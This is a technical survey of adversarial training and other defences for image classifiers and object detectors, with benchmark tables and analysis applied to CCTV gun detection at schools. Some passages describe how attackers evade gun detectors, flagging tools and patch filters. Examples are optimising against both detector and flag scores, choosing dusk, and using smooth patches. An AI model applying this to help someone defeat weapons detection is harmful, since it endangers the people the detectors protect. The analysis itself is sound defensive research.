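A classifier fails under attack either because it was already wrong on the unaltered image or because the attack changed a correct answer. For the CIFAR-10 network above, the 54.2% of failures under 20-step PGD consist of 12.7 points of ordinary errors and 41.5 points of changed answers. TRADES, a training method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), gives each kind of failure its own term:

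minimise over θ: E[ L(x, θ, y) + β × max over δ of D( f(x), f(x + δ) ) ]

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the classes, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two lists differ. D is zero when the attack leaves the probabilities unchanged. The developer chooses β, and a higher value puts more weight on stability under attack.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture a gun probability of 0.9, and the attack lowers it to 0.5. The ordinary loss is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11, and D is about 0.37. With β = 1 the total is 0.47, and the attack accounts for just over three-quarters of it. With β = 6 the total is 2.3, and the attack accounts for about 95%, so training will mostly push the classifier towards stable answers, even if that lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

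The two-measurement example shows why adversarial training may have a drawback. If both measurements follow bell curves, one can calculate a classifier's accuracy for any weight on the fragile measurement B, with the weight on A fixed at 1.

| Weight on B | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 44% |
| 3 | 89% | 68% |
| 0 | 84% | 79% |

More training data wouldn't help here, because the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of both measurements. A developer can use a setting like β to choose a higher or lower row in the table.

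Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved a stronger version of this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their artificial data, any classifier with nearly perfect clean accuracy has almost no robust accuracy. The proof shows that such a conflict can exist, but not how much of the accuracy lost on real photographs comes from it.

The loss of clean accuracy on real photographs varies a lot. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet loses more than 12 points, from 76.5% after ordinary training to 64.0% in the robust version above. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 loses only 2.3 points, from 94.8% to 92.4%, in a recent version trained with generated images. The conflict between accuracy and robustness seems to be mild for CIFAR-10 when training data are plentiful. It could be worse for guns that cover 16 pixels and have almost no texture, because the model has few robust features to use.

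Developers can also combine an ordinary network with a robust one. One such pair on the leaderboard, MixedNUTS, has a clean accuracy of 95.2% and a robust accuracy of 69.7% on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of the ordinary network listed, but it has to run both networks on every image.

### The best scores so far

Croce and colleagues test classifiers with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks described earlier, and also accept results from attacks designed for a particular model. They aim to list the lowest accuracy found for each classifier. These are some of the entries as of May 2026. In the network names, the first number is the number of layers and the second is the factor that multiplies their width.

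| Images and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES (2019), WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best model (2024), WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best model (2024), Swin-L | 78.6% | 59.7% |

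The best ImageNet model, a Swin-L, is more accurate on clean images than the ordinary ResNet-50, but it is a much larger and newer network, so adversarial training may still have reduced its clean accuracy. The list has no entries newer than 2024, and stronger models may exist outside it.

Attacks still succeed fairly often against the best models. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack makes the best model misclassify about 21% of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. On ImageNet, the figure is about 24%, with half the perturbation budget. Even so, defences have improved since 2019. The ordinary networks fail on every image at these budgets, and AutoAttack usually lowers the published score of a good adversarially trained model by only a few points. For example, it lowered one 2020 model's score from a reported 58% to 53.4%.

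Larger networks do better, but the gains shrink as networks grow. The best CIFAR-10 model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which studies how robustness grows with model size, data and computing power. That model has between four and five times as many parameters (estimated from depth and width) as WideResNet-82-8, a smaller network from the same paper, but scores only 2.1 points above the smaller network's 71.6%.

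On ImageNet, one research group trained four sizes of the same convolutional design, ConvNeXt.

| ConvNeXt size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| Small | 74.1% | 52.4% |
| Base | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| Large | 77.0% | 57.7% |

The Large version has roughly seven times as many parameters as the Tiny one and does better on both measures. A developer who can run a larger network may therefore recover some of the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training, though a network of the same size trained without it would probably still do better on clean images.

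### A greater need for data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness takes more examples to learn than ordinary accuracy. They analyse an artificial problem with two classes, each distributed in a bell curve around its own centre. A single labelled example can be enough to train an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in each input.

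*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) provides a fairly clean comparison on real photographs, with leaderboard results for the same design, WideResNet-70-16, trained with and without extra images. The extra images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.1% to 65.9% and clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%. By 2023, training with images from a better generative model had brought the same design to 70.7% robust accuracy and 93.3% clean accuracy.

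Real footage of armed incidents is scarce. Generated footage might help, as generated images did for CIFAR-10, but it would have to resemble what the cameras at the site record. Adding thousands of sharp catalogue pictures of pistols would probably do little to make a detector more robust on blurred, 16-pixel handguns.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary training can usually run for longer than necessary with little harm to accuracy on new images. But in adversarial training, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising while robust accuracy on new images peaks and then falls, often well before training ends. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this decline is gradual and also occurs with PGD training.

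The simplest remedy is to test the model periodically on attacked images from a separate set and keep the version that does best. Rice and colleagues found that this early stopping made ordinary PGD training about as robust as many of the more elaborate methods. Their model scores 53.4% on the leaderboard, slightly above the 53.1% for TRADES, but it is also a wider network.

Li and Spratling (2025) describe a related imbalance, in which many training images that were already hard to attack had excessively large safety margins. Enlarging these margins further does not protect the images that an attacker can already cause the model to misclassify.

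For a gun detector, the separate images should come from cameras that supplied none of the training footage, because the detectors in *CCTV-Gun* did badly on unfamiliar sources. If neighbouring frames from the same video are in both the training set and the separate set, the developer may not notice the decline.

### Changes outside the trained budget

Adversarial training gives no assurance against changes outside the range searched during training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), and its accuracy dropped sharply when changes slightly exceeded that budget. A printed patch is a more practical worry, since no per-pixel budget covers it.

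Adversarial training against small changes to an image can make a classifier less accurate in bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% of the images correctly, while the three adversarially trained models classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. One likely reason is that adversarially trained models rely more on broad differences in brightness, which fog reduces.

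Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, though Croce and colleagues note that the training helps on average across the whole collection of image defects. Cameras at a school gate record fog, so a buyer needs results for the conditions at the site as well as an average.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

A model can resist PGD simply because its gradients are useless to the attacker, which is called gradient masking. Defensive distillation, an early defence that trains one network on the softened outputs of another, is an example. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) reports that it cut one attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% and shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. Damaging changes still existed within the budget, but the attack could no longer find them. Attacks with a better loss function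 later defeated the method.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) traced masked gradients to steps that have no useful gradient (such as rounding pixel values), random changes in the input or the network, and very long computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. An attacker can get round each of these, for example by replacing the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient, or by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues used such methods to defeat most of the defences they examined, but PGD adversarial training held up.

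These are adaptive attacks, because the attacker designs them with knowledge of the defence. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) also reports that many published defences have failed against them. The leaderboard reduces the risk by generally accepting only models that have non-zero gradients, produce output without randomness, and don't run an optimisation for each image. These rules exclude some legitimate defences, but they make a standard attack a much better guide to robustness.

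Adversarial training can also lead to gradient masking. This happens in catastrophic overfitting, where the gradient at the original image is no longer reliable for finding changes that fool the model.

### Checking a claim of almost no loss

In *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*, Pham, Ho and Doan (2025) describe ATWR, a method that trains on clean and attacked images together and penalises large weights. They report that it reduced the loss of accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from as much as 65.9 points to zero. The perturbation limit was 0.1, or about 25/255, three times the leaderboard's, so this result would be far ahead of the best model there. A second method, EATR, trains on images from four attacks at once.

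The table shows their accuracies for one network, ResNet50. BIM is PGD without the random start, and the C&W attack searches for a small change that alters the label.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 61.3% | 43.8% | 47.8% | 84.1% |
| ATWR | 87.8% | 18.4% | 87.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EATR | 83.8% | 41.6% | 83.8% | 21.3% | 68.8% |

On the leaderboard, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of zero at 8/255, but the ordinarily trained model in this table keeps 43.8% accuracy under PGD with a much larger budget. The attack used here may therefore have been too weak. Before testing a defence, a researcher should strengthen the attack until it defeats the undefended model, because resisting a weaker attack is little evidence that the defence works.

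ATWR loses almost no accuracy under PGD but all of it under BIM, which is also odd because the two attacks are nearly the same and Pham and colleagues give the same budget and step size for both. One possible cause is that the test used their training formula for PGD, which takes a single step of 2/255 and so covers less than a tenth of the budget. Gradient masking is another possibility, though it would probably have weakened BIM as well. Whatever the cause, this network's robust accuracy under the four attacks together is zero.

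EATR looks more promising. Its accuracy under BIM is 21.3%, which may be good given that the attack used three times the usual perturbation budget. Checking this would require running AutoAttack at 8/255 and comparing the result with the leaderboard, then trying an adaptive attack. Pham and colleagues report neither test, but they have published their code, so others can run both.

The loss of accuracy under attack also means little without the accuracy on clean images. With a third method, ATGR, five of the six networks lose no accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they classify only 9.4% of the clean images correctly, about as many as by guessing. They probably give every image the same label, and no attack can lower the accuracy of a model that does that. Identical accuracy on clean and attacked images is no evidence that these networks can tell the two apart, so it doesn't support Pham and colleagues'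 suggestion to use them to detect attacks.

The paper also reports two accuracies for ATWR under C&W that need reconciling. With the same network and images, accuracy is 91.5% in a table comparing defences but 0.0% in the detailed results. Almost all the detailed results for the three methods are whole multiples of 1/320, which suggests that the team tested on 320 images rather than the full test set of 10,000. With 320 images, chance alone can move a result by up to about five percentage points in either direction.

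Two more checks apply to any claim of this kind. One is to raise the budget until the model fails. Once the attacker can change each value by half the full range, every image can become the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which is impossible against an effective attack. The second is to attack the model with images computed on a different model. If these fool the model more often than a white-box attack does, the white-box attack isn't working properly, often because the gradients are masked.

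### When robustness is worth the lost accuracy

Consider two made-up gun detectors with the same false alarm rate. Model A, trained in the ordinary way, finds 95% of guns in clean footage and 5% under attack. Model B, trained adversarially, finds 88% and 55%. If a share p of the armed intruders attack the detector, the models find

A: 95 − 90p  B: 88 − 33p

per cent of the guns. The two are equal when 7 = 57p, so B finds more guns once p exceeds about 12%.

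| Share of intruders who attack the detector | A finds | B finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 88.0% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 86.4% |
| 12.3% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| 30% | 68.0% | 78.1% |

This calculation treats every missed gun as equally harmful. Someone who sets out to defeat the detector may also have planned the rest of the assault more carefully. If missing such a person does five times as much harm, the break-even share falls to 7 ÷ (7 + 5 × 50), or about 2.7%.

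The choice of detector can also affect p, which the calculation treats as fixed, because attackers decide whether to attack. An attack lowers the chance of detection by 90 percentage points with A but only 33 with B, so fewer people may think it worth the effort against B. Suppose 20% of intruders would attack A but only 5% would attack B. A then finds 77% of the guns and B finds 86.4%. If the school had assumed a share of 5% for both, it would have chosen A.

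Past incidents are a poor guide to p for the same reason. A school's detector may go years without an attack, until someone publishes a pattern that works against model A. After that, most intruders who know about the pattern could use it.

An attacker can also choose when to attack, which counts against B. B's 55% is an average over all conditions. Suppose B finds 80% of attacked guns in good light and 30% in poor light, with half the test footage in each. An attacker who knows this will wait for dusk, so the relevant figure is 30%. If A still finds 5%, the break-even share of attacks rises from 12% to about 22%. If the attacker can use a patch or some other change that B's training didn't cover, B may find no more attacked guns than A does, and A is then the better choice for any share of attacks below 100%.

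## Adversarial training and other defences tested on object detectors

Developers can train an object detector on attacked images with the same min-max method used for classifiers, replacing the classification loss with the detection loss. This makes the detector more robust, but it usually reduces accuracy on clean images more than it does for classifiers. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022) reports that an early robust detector had an mAP of 48.0 on clean photographs, compared with 77.5 for an ordinary one.

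The studies below tested detectors of everyday objects, road signs and objects seen from the air. None reports results for a weapon class, so a gun detector's scores could be quite different.

### Conflicting losses and neglected objects

An attacker can brighten or darken each pixel, and the change that raises one of a detector's losses can lower another. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the classification loss at a rate of 3 and lowers the localisation loss at a rate of 2. The total loss rises at a rate of 1, so FGSM brightens the pixel, even though this makes the position of the box more accurate. If the localisation loss fell at a rate of 4 instead, FGSM would darken the pixel, and the classification loss would fall.

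*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) found a conflict between the classification and localisation losses in SSD, a detector that labels and locates objects in a single pass. The gradients of the two losses differed in size and only partly matched in direction. An attack on either loss also damaged the other task, because both tasks use features from the same base network.

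Most images also contain several objects. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, found that an attack on the total loss can leave some objects correctly detected, because one object with a huge loss, or one class with many objects, can account for most of the total. A detector trained on such images learns little about the objects that the attack did not affect. Rare classes are at a further disadvantage because few training images contain them.

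### Training on the more damaging of two attacks

Zhang and Wang's method, MTD, attacks the classification and localisation losses separately. It first changes each pixel of a training image by a random amount, within a budget of 8 levels out of 255. From that starting image it makes two adversarial images, one with an FGSM step that raises the classification loss and one with an FGSM step that raises the localisation loss. It then trains the detector on whichever of the two has the higher total loss.

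They trained SSD on about 16,000 photographs from VOC, which has 20 classes, and tested it on 4,952 others. The table gives the mAP. DAG and RAP are published attacks that the training did not use.

| Training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Attacks on the total loss, as for a classifier | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
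| Classification attacks only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Localisation attacks only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

MTD scored higher in every column than the recipe copied directly from classifiers. On COCO, which has 80 classes, it raised mAP under RAP from 2.8 to 16.5 but lowered mAP on clean images from 39.8 to 27.8.

Zhang and Wang report that the robust detector still failed in some cases, including on small objects and on classes that look alike. A distant handgun is small and looks like a phone, so it probably belongs in both groups.

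### Giving each class the same weight

Chen and colleagues changed the loss that the training attack tries to raise. They cap the loss of each object, average within each class, and then average over the classes in the image:

L = (1/C) × Σ_c (1/n_c) × Σ_j ( ℓ_cls + ℓ_loc )

where C is the number of classes in the image, n_c is the number of candidate boxes that match objects of class c, and the inner sum runs over those boxes.

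Suppose 18 candidate boxes match people and two match a gun. An ordinary average gives the gun's boxes 10% of the weight, so the attack mostly targets the people. The class-aware loss raises the gun's share to 50%. But this only changes the balance within an image. If one training image in a hundred shows a gun, the other 99 still don't train the detector to find guns under attack.

Class-aware training made small gains over the team's own fast version of MTD. On VOC, it reached an mAP of 22.4 under a ten-step classification attack, compared with 22.1 for fast MTD, and 51.3 compared with 46.6 on clean images. On COCO, where images contain more objects and classes, it scored 14.2 compared with 13.0 under the same attack, and the clean scores were nearly equal.

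Chen and colleagues' results vary widely between classes, although they say that their method improves robustness evenly across them. Under the class-aware attack, average precision was 43.5 for cars and 31.6 for people, but 10.0 for bottles, 9.4 for potted plants and 3.3 for cows. Average precision for cows was slightly higher, at 5.8, with a version of the training that ignored class.

### Separate filters for clean and attacked images

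Dong and colleagues investigated why accuracy on clean images had fallen. When they trained an MTD-trained detector a little further on clean images, its loss rose on most attacked images. Further training on attacked images likewise raised the loss on clean images, and the effect was stronger. In the first few layers, the gradients for the two kinds of image sometimes pointed in opposite directions.

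Their detector, RobustDet, therefore uses different parameters for clean and adversarial images. A small network called a discriminator checks each image for signs of an attack, and its output determines how the detector mixes several sets of filters. The detector is also trained to learn features from which it can reconstruct the clean image. Dong and colleagues report that RobustDet performs about as well as ordinary SSD on clean images and has good robustness to attacks.

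Li, Chen and Hu (2023) retested RobustDet in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* and did not reproduce its reported robustness. They attacked the released model with the same budget of 8 and changed only the step size of PGD. Earlier studies had used steps as large as the whole budget, while Li and colleagues took 20 steps of 2 levels. Under a classification attack, RobustDet's average precision was 0.7, compared with 41.5 in the original paper and 1.3 for an undefended SSD.

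According to Li and colleagues, the discriminator recognised only large perturbations and missed attacks that used several small steps. For those attacks, the detector presumably used its filters for clean images, which offer no protection. This failure resembles catastrophic overfitting in classifiers.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still uses the original scores to rank RobustDet above both MTD and class-aware training.

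### Starting from a robust backbone

Developers usually take a backbone from a classifier trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet, then fine-tune the whole detector on a smaller set of images labelled with bounding boxes. The methods above used backbones pretrained on clean images, or no pretrained backbone. Li and colleagues instead started from a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet. Several such backbones are free to download.

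They then fine-tuned the detector on attacked VOC images, with smaller updates to the backbone so that it kept its robustness. They used free adversarial training, which takes about as much computation as ordinary training. Each backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation. The method uses each batch four times in a row, so it can make a quarter as many passes through the data.

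These are the results for Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, under their stronger test.

| Training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Class-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Attacks on the total loss | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| MTD | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| Class-aware | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| Attacks on the total loss, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
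| MTD, robust backbone | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 | 33.2 |
| Class-aware, robust backbone | 69.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 | 33.7 |

The backbone added about 11 points on clean images and about 13 under the classification attack. The choice between the three training attacks made almost no difference. Results for SSD were similar, though the gain from the backbone was smaller.

This contradicts Zhang and Wang, who found that attacks on the total loss gave a much weaker detector than MTD. They trained SSD from scratch, whereas Li and colleagues started with a detector already trained on clean images, which may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues' later comparison deserves more weight because its test was harder and the same for every method. The gradients may conflict, but avoiding that conflict seems to matter much less than the choice of backbone.

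This approach requires no extra pictures of guns to train a weapons detector, because the backbone gets its robustness from ordinary photographs. But the best of these detectors lost over 10 points on clean images, and the classification attack more than halved the remaining score.

### Mixing attacks with different aims

In the second half of their benchmark, Winter and colleagues tested which attacks make the best training data. They fine-tuned COCO-trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN detectors on VOC2007 photographs altered by the four attacks from the first half: OSFD (mixed errors), EBAD and CAA (mislabelling), and PhantomSponges (false objects). Some training sets combined attacks, with each attack applied to different photographs.

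The table gives YOLOv3's mAP. The last column gives its lowest score in eight tests, which include weaker settings of the same attacks and a version of OSFD computed on Faster R-CNN.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD | PhantomSponges | Lowest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 | 6.0 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 | 8.3 |
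| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 | 27.3 |
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 75.4 | 38.1 | 39.3 | 36.9 | 66.2 | 36.9 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 | 49.4 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 | 53.0 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 | 53.5 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% CAA | 73.1 | 67.5 | 58.4 | 68.2 | 67.4 | 58.4 |
| 50% OSFD, 50% CAA | 72.2 | 67.6 | 59.5 | 67.2 | 66.8 | 59.5 |
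| 33% OSFD, 33% CAA, 34% clean | 71.7 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 59.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (ε = 50) | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 | 64.8 |
| 50% OSFD, 50% EBAD (ε = 50) | 71.9 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 67.2 | 67.1 | 65.2 |
| 25% OSFD, 75% EBAD (ε = 50) | 70.8 | 69.5 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 65.5 |

Mixing OSFD with strong EBAD images gave the best overall result. When EBAD images made up a quarter of the mix, the lowest score rose to 64.8, compared with 53.5 for training on the best single attack, and clean mAP was only 2.8 points below that of the original detector. Faster R-CNN showed the same pattern, with a lowest score of 62.1 for this mix and 51.5 for OSFD alone. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to the different aims of the two attacks, which force the detector to learn features that resist errors in both position and label. The mix isn't the best defence against every attack;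 for example, training on PhantomSponges alone gives the best protection against PhantomSponges.

Fine-tuning on clean VOC images alone raised mAP under the weakest version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7, probably because the detector adapted to the kind of photograph in the test. The second row of the table is therefore a fairer baseline than the first for measuring what adversarial training adds.

The team also tried mixing clean images into the training set, and concluded that training only on attacked images is better. This is clearly true for CAA. When only a quarter of YOLOv3's training images were attacked with CAA, instead of all of them, its mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0, while its mAP on clean images rose by 2 points. The case is weaker for training on OSFD. When a quarter of Faster R-CNN's training images were attacked with OSFD, its clean mAP was 3.3 points higher than with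 a fully attacked set, and its mAP under OSFD was still 58.0, compared with 67.4.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the test attacks were computed on the trained detector. Winter and colleagues describe computing attacks on the detector they wanted to defend, but don't say that they computed them again after training. Several scores suggest that they didn't. For example, the detector trained on strong EBAD images scored 70.0 under weak EBAD, higher than its 68.7 on clean images, which would be odd if the attack had been computed on that detector. If the test attacks were computed on the original detector, the table measures resistance to old attacks, and an attacker with a copy of the new detector could do much more damage. *IPG* (2025), a study of training on adversarial patches, addresses this problem by attacking the model again after training.

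*LipSSD* (2026) notes that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack, perturbation budget and loss, so its benefits may not carry over to other attacks. Training on a mix of attacks reduces this dependence but can't remove it.

### When the rarest class matters most

An average over 20 classes is a poor guide to any one of them. A fall of 2.8 points in mAP could mean that every class lost 2.8 points, or that one class lost 56 and the rest lost nothing. If that one class were guns, the detector would be useless for detecting weapons, though its mAP would have barely changed. Winter and colleagues give no scores by class, and Chen and colleagues' results for cows and bottles show that robustness can vary widely between classes.

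Robustness learned for one class may also fail to protect another. *AdROD* (2026), a study of patch attacks on detectors for self-driving cars, compared a detector adversarially trained on attacked stop signs with one trained on attacked people. Both were tested on attacked stop signs, with a different type of patch from the one used in training, and the detector trained on people did noticeably worse. A surveillance detector trained mostly on attacked pictures of people might likewise gain little robustness to attacks on gun detection.

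A developer could train the detector on more images with guns and apply an attack that hides the gun to those images. The harmless images would need fabrication attacks, because a detector trained only to resist hiding may start to report guns that aren't there. This takes the idea of mixing attacks with different aims and adapts it to a detector with a single class, for which mislabelling attacks like EBAD are of little use. Nobody seems to have tested it on weapons, and Winter and colleagues had no vanishing attack in their training sets. Any comparison should hold the false alarm rate constant.

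*ARMOR* (2026) presents a method for detectors with little training data, developed for aerial images. It masks the background outside the labelled boxes and pastes random patches on the objects, without optimising an attack. Both steps need only the boxes already in the training set. The paper reports that this reduced robust overfitting and remained effective against attackers who knew about the defence. However, even a small patch could cover most of a 16-pixel handgun, so the method would probably need close-up footage.

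### Defences that come with a guarantee

Other defences do not change how the detector is trained. They rely on different assumptions about the attack, and only some have provable guarantees of robustness. The table is based on descriptions by Winter and colleagues.

| Defence | What it assumes about the attack | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing (2020) | The overall change (L2) stays within a set length | Limits on how far the outputs can move |
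| DetectorGuard (2021) | A patch hides an object | Provable protection against hiding, in cases that it can certify |
| ObjectSeeker (2023) | A patch of unknown appearance and position | The same, by masking |
| SAC (2022) | The patch resembles the noisy ones used in training | Nothing |
| Jedi (2023) | The patch has unusually high entropy (dense, irregular detail) | Nothing |
| PAD (2024) | The patch doesn't fit the scene and differs from its surroundings | Nothing |

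Chiang and colleagues introduced median smoothing for detectors, and it works with any detector without retraining. The software makes many copies of a frame, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them and takes the median of the outputs. Suppose that a share p of the copies gives the gun a score above the threshold. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, then after any change with an overall length of ε the share is still at least

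Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 84% and ε = σ, at least about half the copies still give a high score, so the median score stays at the threshold or above it.

The guarantee is weak because ε measures the whole change, while σ is the noise in each single value. Noise of 25 levels makes a picture very grainy, yet it protects only against changes with an overall length of up to 25. A change of that length is enough to shift 625 of the 1,228,800 values in a 640 by 640 frame by one level each. Even if 99.9% of the copies gave a high score, the guarantee would cover only changes up to about three times that length. The unnoticeable two-level shift from the earlier example has a length of 2,217. Li and colleagues describe certified methods for detectors as limited to tiny perturbations, and in 2026 *LipSSD* still called them early-stage.

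Guarantees against patch attacks cover changes within a limited area of the image, however much the pixels there change. DetectorGuard uses a robustly trained classifier to scan every part of the image for objects. If the classifier finds an object that none of the detector's boxes accounts for, the system raises an alert. For weapons detection, the classifier would have to distinguish guns from phones and hands, or almost every frame would trigger an alert.

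ObjectSeeker masks parts of the image so that, wherever the patch is, some masked versions don't contain it. *AdROD* reports that this defence is less effective when the patch overlaps the object, presumably because a mask that covers the patch then also covers part of the object. This matters for weapons detection because someone could hold a gun in front of a jacket with an adversarial pattern.

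### Removing the patch

SAC, Jedi and PAD are designed to find a patch and remove it before the detector analyses the image. SAC uses a trained network to mark the patch pixel by pixel, then completes the outline and fills in the area. Because this network is trained on noisy patches, SAC is less effective against natural-looking ones. Jedi searches for high-entropy regions and uses an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds data) to complete the suspicious area. PAD needs no training, so it doesn't depend on a sample of known patches.

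An attacker who knows the rule a filter uses to find patches can design a patch that does not fit it. Jedi, which looks for dense detail, did worse against smooth-textured patches in the *AdROD* tests. An attacker may therefore be able to get past this kind of filter with a smoother patch, though the patch would be somewhat weaker.

Removal can also make a weapons detector miss a gun, if the gun lies inside the area that the software removes. A test on unattacked footage with busy backgrounds, such as patterned clothes, would show how often this happens.

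### Flagging attacked images

A flagging tool leaves the image unchanged and warns that someone may have tampered with it. SCEME, for example, learns which objects usually appear together and in what surroundings, using a separate autoencoder for each class. At run time, it flags objects that don't fit their context. Winter and colleagues also list an attack, ADC, that fools the detector and evades such context checks at the same time.

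The general method is simple if the attacker has access to both models. To hide a gun, the attacker minimises

gun score + λ × flag score

where λ sets the balance between hiding the gun and avoiding the flag. In 2017 the researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published flagging methods for classifiers and defeated all of them with attacks designed for the purpose. Most of the methods had looked good against attackers who didn't know about them.

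One later method, RADAR, trains the flagging tool on such attacks, using images optimised to fool both the classifier and the tool. Its developers claim that this makes the tool much better at recognising adaptive attacks, without loss of clean accuracy. They tested it on small-image classifiers, so the claim may not extend to object detectors. RADAR applies adversarial training to a second model, so it probably has the same limits as adversarial training elsewhere. RobustDet's discriminator was also meant to recognise attacked images, and a change of step size was enough to defeat it.

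At a school entrance, a flag could alert the analyst to a vanishing attack. But if the tool wrongly flags one frame in a thousand, it produces about 86 false flags a day for a single camera analysed at one frame per second.

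## Physical trials with objects, cameras and X-ray scanners

An attacker who can't access the video stream has to change something in front of the camera. Distance, angle, light and the camera alter the adversarial pattern before it reaches the detector. Physical attacks are therefore usually weaker than digital ones, and their success varies more from frame to frame.

The camera experiments below used cars, people, road signs and small printed objects, so the results may differ for weapons. The X-ray experiments tested detectors of firearms and knives.

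### What a scene does to a pattern

In a digital attack, the model receives x + δ, exactly as the attacker computed it. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, a benchmark of physical attacks, describe two further steps in a physical attack. In simplified notation, the model receives

x + C(P(δ))

where P is the effect of printing or painting the pattern, and C is the effect of the scene and the camera.

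Distance mainly destroys fine detail. Suppose a camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers about 5 metres of the scene at a distance of 3 metres. One centimetre then spans about four pixels. At 12 metres it spans one pixel, or a third of a pixel after the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide. A pattern of one-centimetre light and dark squares would then reach the detector as an even grey.

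A flat surface turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide, and folds in clothing hide parts of a pattern. If the light drops by half, a difference of 40 brightness levels between two patches shrinks to about 20, assuming the camera responds in proportion to the light. The camera may brighten the picture to compensate, but this also amplifies the sensor's noise. A change of 8 levels, typical of the digital experiments, would mostly disappear. Physical attacks therefore use bold patterns, which people can usually see.

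A printed pattern also has to be a compromise between all the conditions in which the camera might see it. Changes in these conditions probably hurt vanishing attacks more than fabrication attacks. Someone carrying a rifle towards an entrance passes through every distance. If the pattern fails between 8 and 3 metres, a person at walking pace gives the detector about 100 frames in which to find the gun. An attacker who wants to cause a false alarm can stand still at a single spot where the pattern works.

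### Twenty-three attacks in a driving simulator

Attacks are hard to compare fairly in outdoor tests because the light and camera angle change between photographs. Lian and colleagues therefore used CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic graphics. They applied 23 published attack patterns to virtual cars, pedestrians and road signs, and tested 48 detectors of everyday objects. Each main test used 7,200 images covering ten kinds of weather, five distances and 16 viewing angles. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) later published a peer-reviewed version of the benchmark.

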